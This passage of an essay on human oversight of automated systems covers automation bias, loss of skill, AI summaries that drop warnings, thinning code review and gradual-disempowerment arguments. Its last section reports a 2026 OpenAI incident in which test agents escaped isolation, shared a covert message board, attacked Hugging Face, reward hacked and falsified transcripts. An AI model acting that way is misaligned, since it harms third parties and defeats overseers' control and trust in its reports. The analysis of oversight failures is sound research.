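The same officer more than halves the number of errors when the program is poor but increases it when the program is good. At these rates, she reduces errors only if the program is wrong in more than about 6 percent of cases.

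Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate the spread of chatbots, but a later trial had a similar result. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. The participants were seeking advice rather than overseeing a system, but they also often failed to benefit from models that performed well on their own.

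The AI Act's stated purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so average accuracy is not the only measure that matters. An officer who wrongly cancels a few real debts but stops the agency from accusing innocent people of fraud may be worth having, even if total errors rise. But to make that argument, the agency needs to know how many real debts the officer wrongly cancels and how many false accusations the officer prevents.

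### Why checking weakens

People are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained one, they missed 30 percent. If officers are affected similarly, the good program in the table would be harder to check than the poor one, because an officer who has just approved 24 correct decisions does not expect the next one to be wrong.

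Reviewers also need time to look at other evidence, and telling them about automation bias would not give them that time. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between never consulting the evidence that contradicts the machine, which they compare to negligence, and seeing that evidence but following the machine anyway, which they treat as excessive deference. They add that if an organisation gives its staff more cases than anyone could check, the resulting errors should not count as automation bias, because the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

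Employees also have the incentive to defer that Johnson described, because they usually have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the machine. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give the example of NarxCare, software that scores American patients for their risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that the score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, and she can avoid that risk by refusing, even if the patient has cancer and needs the drug.

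### Bainbridge's ironies and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, and operators are left to watch the machine and take over when it fails, which is likely to happen when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators therefore have to handle the hardest situations without the practice they would have got from the routine work that is now automated.

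Watching is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research from the 1940s and 1950s showing that people cannot stay effectively attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it is also unclear how a person could tell in real time that one of those decisions is wrong.

Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants were relying on skills that operators had acquired by working manually, and that the next generation would not have them. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise in a simulator. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, extends the worry to firms that stop hiring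 juniors because AI does their work, but offers no new data.

Some evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients.

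The fall is larger than chance would easily explain, but the study does not prove that AI caused it. Doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without the AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The clinics also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before. The AI could have partly made up for a loss of skill, but tired doctors or healthier patients would explain the result equally well. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years, and the doctors may only have become less attentive when the AI was off. A stronger trial would randomly give some doctors the AI for several months and then test everyone without it.

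Article 14 does not mention practice. If Bainbridge is right, the article should require overseers to handle some cases without the system, and more of them as the system becomes more reliable.

### The screeners who overrode wrong scores

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better than most of these experiments suggest. They decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since 2016 a program has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, estimating the risk that the county will later have to remove the child from home. For a time a technical fault gave the program wrong data about some families, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low.

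In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and their decisions matched the corrected scores better than the scores they were shown. This held even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the program.

Several conditions helped the call screeners. They had spoken to the person who made the report, and they could look up the family's records themselves, including information that the fault had kept out of the score. The county told them to treat the score as one piece of evidence among others. Many had presumably screened calls before the program existed, so they still had the manual skills that Bainbridge feared would disappear.

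The study shows that staff noticed something was wrong in individual cases, but it doesn't show that the children were better off, because even the corrected score is only a prediction. Overriding one family's score is also only single-loop learning, because it doesn't change the program.

Elsewhere, the authority to disagree with a score was not enough. Green cites evidence that American judges often overrule risk scores that favour releasing a defendant before trial, and that they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Like the Allegheny staff, judges know things that the score leaves out, but their feedback is selective because they never find out whether someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble.

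The Allegheny case suggests that Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output, should also require that they have other evidence about the person concerned. An officer with a payslip or a recorded telephone call can check the score against it, but one who sees only the score and an explanation of it can judge little more than whether the explanation sounds plausible.

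### Green's demand for proof

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by having an employee approve each decision. Others call for human discretion or "meaningful" oversight, but none of those calling for meaningful oversight defines it well enough to show whether a particular arrangement qualifies. No policy in the survey requires agencies to test the people and the algorithm together before they start using the algorithm.

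He also thinks human reviewers protect managers and suppliers more than they protect the public. When police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The AI Act's two-person rule is meant for matches like this one, but national law could exempt the police from it.

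Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before using it. An agency would first show that an algorithm suits the decision at all. If the decision needs a lot of individual judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency could largely automate the decision. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them. Developers would run these experiments first with members of the public, which is cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would publish the results, and the plan would need approval from an elected body or through a public consultation. Afterwards, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

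Asking staff whether the system helps them would not replace such experiments, because staff can be wrong about this. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time, although they believed the tools had made them faster.

The experiments would be expensive because good programs make few mistakes. If a program is wrong in one case out of 100, 50 officers would have to review 200 cases each to see 100 errors in total. The agency could save money by planting more errors, but the officers would then probably catch a larger share of them than in real work, for the reason Wolfe and colleagues found. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that there is still no clear standard for effective oversight, so regulators would have to decide what result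 is good enough.

A more basic objection is that Green puts the burden of proof on the algorithm alone. Officers working without it also make mistakes, and he cites research in which algorithms predicted more accurately than public servants. If a trial takes two years, people live with the officers' mistakes in the meantime. A fairer rule would test the existing way of deciding by the same standard, which Green's experiments could do by including officers who work unaided.

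Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and Green's proposal would require evidence that they can. The provider could run the early experiments, but the organisation using the system would have to run the final one with its own staff and workload. If those staff failed to catch errors, the organisation could not use the system, even if the manual was good.

### What the reviewer is for

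Crootof and colleagues ask the more basic question of what lawmakers want the person to do. They list nine possible roles and note that one person often has several at once.

| Role | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected |
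| Accountability | Bear liability or blame |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done, or represent human values |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system |

The roles need different people and different tests. A hospital program may assume that a patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor in a corrective role has to know that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one. Someone in a friction role can succeed without correcting anything, by limiting how many people the police can identify in a day, but the same slowness would be dangerous in an emergency. A benefits officer whose role is to take the blame only has to be named on the file and doesn't need to see any payslips.

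Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act because it made nobody responsible for the person and the machine as a combined system. Providers had to design for oversight, while users only had to follow the instructions. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this by requiring users to appoint competent overseers with authority. The Act does not explicitly require employers to limit the overseers' workload or prevent fatigue, although regulators could read its phrase "necessary support" as including both.

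Under their approach, Article 14 would require each provider and user to state the overseer's roles and what she needs for each. The article currently gives her the means to correct errors and stop the system, but it does not cover explaining a decision to the person it affects. Other parts of EU law give people some rights to an explanation, but the official who has to provide it may not be the one who oversaw the system. If one official is to do both, the agency would have to give her the time to understand the case as well as the power to change the result.

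## AI systems that write and filter what managers read

A manager with the time and power to change a decision still depends on what she has read about it. Many organisations now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose which records she sees, summarise them and draft the reply she signs.

Suppose the director of the benefits office with the nine-week backlog asks an AI assistant whether the new checks on overpayments are working. The assistant searches 4,000 case notes, selects the 20 that best match her question, condenses them into a page and drafts a memo that recommends keeping the checks. Thirty other notes contain complaints that departure forms are waiting too long. These notes concern tenants who receive too little, so they match a question about overpayments poorly and the assistant selects none of them. Every sentence of the memo may be accurate,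 but the director still does not know about the backlog or that anyone has complained.

### The Chancellor Trap

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares this arrangement with imperial China. An emperor had the final say over everything, but he could not see the provinces or read every document, so he relied on ministers, messengers and secretaries. Niu argues that practical power moved to whoever controlled the documents, even when nobody challenged the emperor's right to decide. Niu describes three episodes in which this happened and finds an AI counterpart for each.

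Disagreeing can become too dangerous. At the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him and others kept silent. He later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, so everyone learned that correcting him was dangerous. Niu sees a parallel in how developers train language models. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. If the raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, which is known as sycophancy. Prendergast's yes-men, who guess their manager's opinion and repeat it, seem a closer parallel than frightened courtiers, because models don't fear punishment. However, an assistant doesn't have to guess when a manager types his opinion into the question.

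Control of routing needs no lies at all. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. In Niu's example, a report of famine that arrived after he had approved a military campaign could not affect that decision. AI assistants that search an organisation's files make a similar selection. Software turns the question and each document into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. It then scores how closely a document's vector d points in the same direction as the question's vector q:

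similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The model receives only the few documents that the search scores highest, so it cannot pass on an objection that appears only in the others. The reader does not see what the search left out.

Niu also describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a failure of routing. The tax authority used an algorithm to pick out possible fraud and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Flagged families went into strict enforcement and debt collection. Officers could in theory review each file, but in practice a flagged family could hardly escape suspicion.

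People who draft decisions for someone else to approve can gain influence over those decisions. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep power for himself, which left more documents than one man could handle. Secretaries began to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved it in red ink or wrote his own. According to the dynasty's official history, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Rejecting a draft took more effort than approving it, because it meant working through the problem again.

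Niu's modern example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which an American lawyer filed a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked professional, and checking each case would have taken much longer than accepting it. The airline's lawyers discovered the error when they could not find the cases, but an internal memo has no opposing lawyer to check it.

### Safer states or quieter ones?

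The historical episodes make the mechanisms plausible but cannot show that digital administration hides failures today. Niu therefore tests the narrower prediction that the public hears of fewer AI failures as governments become more digitised.

The data cover ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu records whether the AI Incident Database, a catalogue built from press reports and other public sources, lists at least one incident. A United Nations index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, measures digitisation. The main model is

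incident(i, t) = a(i) + b × digitisation(i, t − 1) + c × t + error,

plus controls such as income per head. The constant a(i) absorbs everything about country i that stays the same, so the estimate of b depends on changes within each country. The term c × t allows for a steady trend over time.

Niu estimates b at −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498, so a rise of 0.1 in the index goes with a 10-percentage-point fall in the probability of a recorded incident. This result is significant only at the 10 percent level. In a second model, better suited to a yes-or-no outcome, the same rise goes with a fall of almost half in the odds of a recorded incident, and the result is significant at the 5 percent level. But this model uses only six countries, because the other four had incidents in every year or in none. A stricter test that accounts for the small number of countries gives a p-value of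 about 0.10.

The measures are also a poor match for the theory. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the 80 observations contain only 40 to 50 separate measurements of digitisation. The incident database includes failures by private companies, such as self-driving car accidents, which a government's online services seem unlikely to keep out of the news. In another of Niu's models, countries with "coordinated" market economies, such as Germany, were about 30 points less likely to have a recorded incident than "liberal" ones, which are mostly English-speaking. Part of that gap could come from the languages in which the database's editors find their stories.

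Even a precise estimate would have two explanations. If a country has F failures in a year and a share v of them become public, the expected number of recorded incidents is F × v. A country with 100 failures, 5 percent of them public, and a country with 50 failures, 10 percent of them public, would each be expected to record five. Niu accepts that the data cannot show whether a low count means that fewer failures happened or that fewer became public.

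Niu offers one piece of evidence for hidden failures. Among country-years with at least one recorded incident, digitisation did not predict the number of incidents per million people. If digitised states were simply safer, one might expect this number to fall too. But the estimate is imprecise, and the results table lists 80 observations both for this model and for the one that includes years without incidents, so it is unclear whether Niu actually excluded those years.

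The paper also cites Robodebt and the Dutch scandal as examples of harm that built up in highly digitised states. These cases prove that harm can build up this way, but not how common it is, because researchers know about them only because somebody exposed them. Robodebt also doesn't fit well as an example of silence, because there was plenty of public evidence, which the department ignored.

The panel gives little reason to prefer either explanation. Niu is right that a clean public record cannot distinguish between them, but this follows from the formula, not from the estimates.

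### Agreement, summaries and lost objections

Experiments on the models themselves provide more direct evidence. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues asked three leading models questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. In about 15 percent of cases, the model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. It changed a wrong answer to a correct one about three times as often, so giving way is not always a fault. Newer models may behave differently, but an assistant that cannot tell a good objection from a confident one may still abandon a correct answer when a mistaken manager disputes it.

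AI summaries can omit a document's warnings even when nobody asks for a favourable version. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the scientists had, even when told to be accurate. In a comparison with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing such a generalisation. For example, a summary can turn a finding that a drug helped the patients in one trial into a claim that the drug works, leaving out the limits that would have made a reader careful.

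Some organisations have several AI agents discuss a case and then combine their views. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a study by Gu and colleagues that tested six such arrangements on 3,600 medical cases. The group suppressed a correct minority opinion in 24 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The final answer could also omit important evidence that an agent had mentioned early on. A reader who saw only that answer would not have known that any agent disagreed. The dissenters were AI agents, and a system might treat a doctor's objection differently.

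### Counting silent errors

Seck also compared how many silent errors three AI systems made. Each system judged the same 11 appeals against an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, and could uphold the refusal, overturn it fully or in part, or send the case back. One system, Seck's own design, has separate steps for checking and challenging a decision and then decides whether a person must review it. The other two used common methods for prompting a language model to reason in stages, and had no such review step.

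Seck reports 10, 6 and 5 correct decisions, but the case-by-case results add up to 9, 5 and 4. The counts of silent errors also leave out a case that both standard systems got wrong.

| | Correct, as stated | Correct, from the cases | Silent errors, as stated | Silent errors, from the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seck's system | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard system with reasoning and search | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
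| Standard system with a written plan | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Seck's system made two mistakes and sent both to a person. However, it sent seven of the 11 cases to a person, and picking seven at random would have caught both mistakes 38 percent of the time. Finding no unflagged errors in 11 cases is also compatible with a true rate of such errors as high as 24 percent. Seck chose the cases to expose weaknesses that the system was built to handle, and acknowledges that there were too few to estimate accuracy. The two standard systems had no way to flag a doubtful case, so all of their errors went unflagged.

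When the standard systems made mistakes, they usually did so by approving treatment. In one case, both correctly found that the patient did not meet the insurer's criteria but overturned the refusal anyway. A manager would have had to read the whole analysis, not just the recommendation, to notice the contradiction. Patients' appeals would not reveal such mistakes either.

### When nobody reads the code

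Software companies have gone further than most in letting AI write work that people then approve. A programmer submits each change as a "pull request", which colleagues traditionally review before it enters the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling accepted changes per engineer within a year.

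At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 in ten months, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of them. To estimate AI's contribution, they compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5. The typical change also became larger, so the gain did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

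Human reviewers could not keep up with the number of changes, which grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because the company had more developers. The number of people reviewing grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers filled the gap, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

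| | At the beginning | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People were writing comments on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes went in without any human review.

The company's usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of changes that the company accepted fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the new code had often crashed the product, customers would have complained even if no one had reviewed the code, and engineers would have had to remove it.

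A flat revert rate says much less about errors that nobody notices. Engineers undo a change only if it contains an error and somebody finds it, so

revert rate = share of changes with a serious error × share of those errors that staff find and undo.

If 2 percent of changes initially contained a serious error and staff undid half of those, the revert rate would be 1 percent. If AI then doubled the error rate to 4 percent and less thorough review halved the share of errors that staff found, the revert rate would still be 1 percent. But undetected errors would have risen from one to three per 100 changes, and with 3.1 times as many changes, their total would be about nine times as high. A security hole could remain undetected for years. Engineers may also repair a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it, which does not change the revert rate.

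In the company's records, bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all changes, which may be a sign of trouble. He and colleagues cannot tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix for the same body of code than a new feature, which points towards old faults. But this test misses errors that take longer to appear and repairs by other people. He and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a loss of quality.

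Studies of more organisations also find less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46 percent for changes that did not. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most changes that people made with AI help closed without explicit review.

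However, reviewers do not always neglect AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than changes by people. At He's company, AI-written changes drew about 9 percent more comments from human reviewers than other changes of the same size by the same author. Reviewers there seem to have been wary of AI-written code, but they had far too much code to read.

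### From thin review to the loss of human control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many small losses of this kind could add up to a catastrophe in which humanity permanently loses control of its future, without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, economies and states serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy. These institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and carry out decisions, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy and content. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

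Competition drives the process in this account. A firm that insists on careful human oversight will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, so investors will prefer the rivals. The richest firms can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to protect human jobs or authority. Economic growth may be rapid throughout, so people would see no warning in the usual statistics. In the final stage, people would no longer have enough resources to influence events, or perhaps even to feed themselves.

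Staff can refuse an order, strike, resign or talk to a journalist, so a government that replaces them with software loses people who might have objected to its mistakes. Even when staff do object, the mistake may continue. Compliance officers at Australia's Department of Human Services protested about Robodebt, but it continued for more than two years.

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that the most serious failures of AI systems look like normal operation, involve several parts of an organisation and build up over time. It says these failures also "degrade correction" by weakening the people and procedures that would have caught them. For example, a company whose staff stop reading code may soon have nobody who understands it well enough to find a fault. The paper divides the problem into five layers, from how honestly a system presents its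 evidence to the state of public information as a whole. It offers a framework but no new data, and does not estimate how common such failures are.

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decision-making and isolates people from one another. They say courts, universities and the press cannot survive this because these institutions depend on people who argue, take responsibility and change their minds together. Their case is strongest for institutions that exist partly so that people can argue. Unlike a payroll office, a court that made correct decisions without hearing anyone would have lost part of its purpose.

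He and colleagues have documented that output gets less human review when it grows faster than the number of reviewers. The further steps from reduced review to a permanent loss of human control rest on argument. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues and similar accounts for assuming that technology will keep advancing without interruption. Wars, recessions or public resistance could slow AI down, which would give institutions time to adapt.

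Much also depends on whether people would notice in time. HMRC reversed its child benefit suspensions within three months because thousands of parents lost a payment at once. A loss of influence spread over twenty years would not prompt such a sudden wave of complaints. But several elections would take place in that time, and voters have often forced governments to respond to slow changes such as industrial decline. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments responded because they still needed those voters as workers and taxpayers. Nobody can test this yet, because no state has ever been able to do without its citizens' work and taxes.

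### Human filters were bad too

One objection is that institutions filtered out bad news long before they had AI. People cut the warning about cold from Thiokol's O-ring analysis before it reached NASA's headquarters. Even a language model that dropped such warnings half the time would have given this one a better chance of getting through.

Studies of AI summaries should compare them with the summaries that staff would have written, but the number of independent filters matters as well as the quality of each. Suppose a director has ten deputies, each of whom independently leaves out a warning 80 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If all ten rely on the same AI summary, which leaves out the warning 30 percent of the time, the chance falls to 70 percent. The director is then less likely to hear the warning, even though the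 software is much better than any single deputy. Real deputies often share the same fears and omit the same things, which reduces the advantage of having ten of them.

AI can look for errors that no person has time to find. A model that read transcripts of every call to the Horizon helpline might have revealed much sooner that different branches were reporting the same faults. An organisation can also keep a manager's opinion from an AI assistant, which is hard to do with employees who meet the manager every day.

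Several proposals would use AI to protect disagreement. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes rules for scientific journals run by AI agents that would also suit other organisations. Reviewers would record their judgements before seeing anyone else's. They would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The journal would reward those who re-examined published claims, and corrections would carry through to later work that relied on those claims. Törnberg proposes testing such rules on matched groups of agents, but there are no results yet.

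Niu would require systems to log the documents that they found but left out, with the reason for each, and to attach a counter-argument to every important draft. An official who rejected the counter-argument would have to record why. This would slow decisions down, which is part of Niu's purpose. However, the log would not include documents that the search never considered. In the benefits office, the thirty notes about departure forms might be missed this way because they scored too low. The director would therefore also need to read a few notes picked at random from all 4,000.

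None of these tools alone would have stopped Robodebt. A program could have found the hundreds of tribunal decisions against averaging and summarised their common reasoning in minutes. But the Department of Human Services already had those decisions, and its staff had recalculated the debts one by one.

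## OpenAI in 2026: eight weeks of warnings before the agents were stopped

Like the Robodebt staff, employees of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, repaired parts of a problem and left its cause in place. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own over long periods. In July 2026 agents in these tests left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen some of the agents reach the internet without permission about eight weeks before anyone stopped the tests.

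In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI says that the agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on the isolated environment to contain them. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards, played a smaller part.

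### What staff saw before the intrusion

The agents began to cooperate in May, during training. One agent could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. In many of these training runs, OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

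Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of unauthorised internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was or how the team interpreted what it saw. The leaders who handled a more serious problem in July did not know that the board existed.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but the evaluation asked agents to break into software, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working as intended. The agents had taken administrator rights over the shared service on 26 June, so the responders may have mistaken a real intrusion for part of the test. NORAD's officers made the opposite mistake in November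 1979, when they took an exercise for an attack.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders investigated on 5 July and discovered that it was compromised. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. This is an example of structural secrecy, even though the two groups dealt with the same service in consecutive weeks.

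The July repair was single-loop learning. Staff closed the routes the agents had used, but the decision-makers did not ask why agents meant to work alone had been helping one another. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents reached the internet again and built a new board.

### Hugging Face noticed first

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and had ended by the time OpenAI began stopping the tests. OpenAI's report mentions no alert during those three days. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face discovered the attack itself and went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

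On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and because it had gathered its evidence without OpenAI, the match was an outside check. Its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server, so somebody would probably have linked OpenAI to the incident even without the alert. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

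| Evidence inside OpenAI | Days before the intrusion began | Days before OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised internet access, around 26 May | 46 | 54 |
| Alert traced to an evaluation, 27 June | 14 | 22 |
| Compromised service, 5 July | 6 | 14 |

A 54-day correction lag would be short for a welfare agency, but the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access on several of its systems.

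### What training had rewarded

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the result, a model that cheats successfully gets the same score as one that does the work. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

OpenAI's investigators found cases in which training had rewarded the kind of behaviour that later caused the incident. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time. Its tools did not allow this, so it acquired wider permissions and changed the time. Attempts to probe the environment in this way became more common over a training run that contributed to the experimental model.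 The rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, increased sharply.

These findings may explain why the early July repair failed within days. The experimental model had trained while the first message board and the unauthorised internet access were available, and erasing the board could not remove what the model had learned from using it.

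Broken tasks made the problem worse. The creators of ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 tasks, 22 percent of the total, made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI describes the incident as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", with impossible tasks among them. But the test results from before July would have allowed it to count the tasks that no model had solved.

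### What METR could check

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

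OpenAI's technical report attributes the attack to agents looking for answers online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce valid answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers as well. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so attacking Hugging Face could not improve their scores.

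The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so evidence of the attack was available in plain language while it was happening. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes agents that described the activity as hacking and refused to take part. OpenAI already had programs that checked such reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

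Some agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scoring programs and monitors ultimately receive. Both findings can be true if OpenAI keeps separate logs, but an investigator should not rely on an agent's transcript alone.

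METR was not completely independent. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

A more important limit is that METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's investigation or the events in training. METR confirmed what the agents did in July, but the account of which employees saw the warnings comes from OpenAI alone. The company had little reason to invent warnings it had failed to act on, so those it listed are probably genuine, but it may have left others out.

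### Pressure to release

Before the incident, two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. The company told the Times that it took such concerns seriously but needed to move faster on security.

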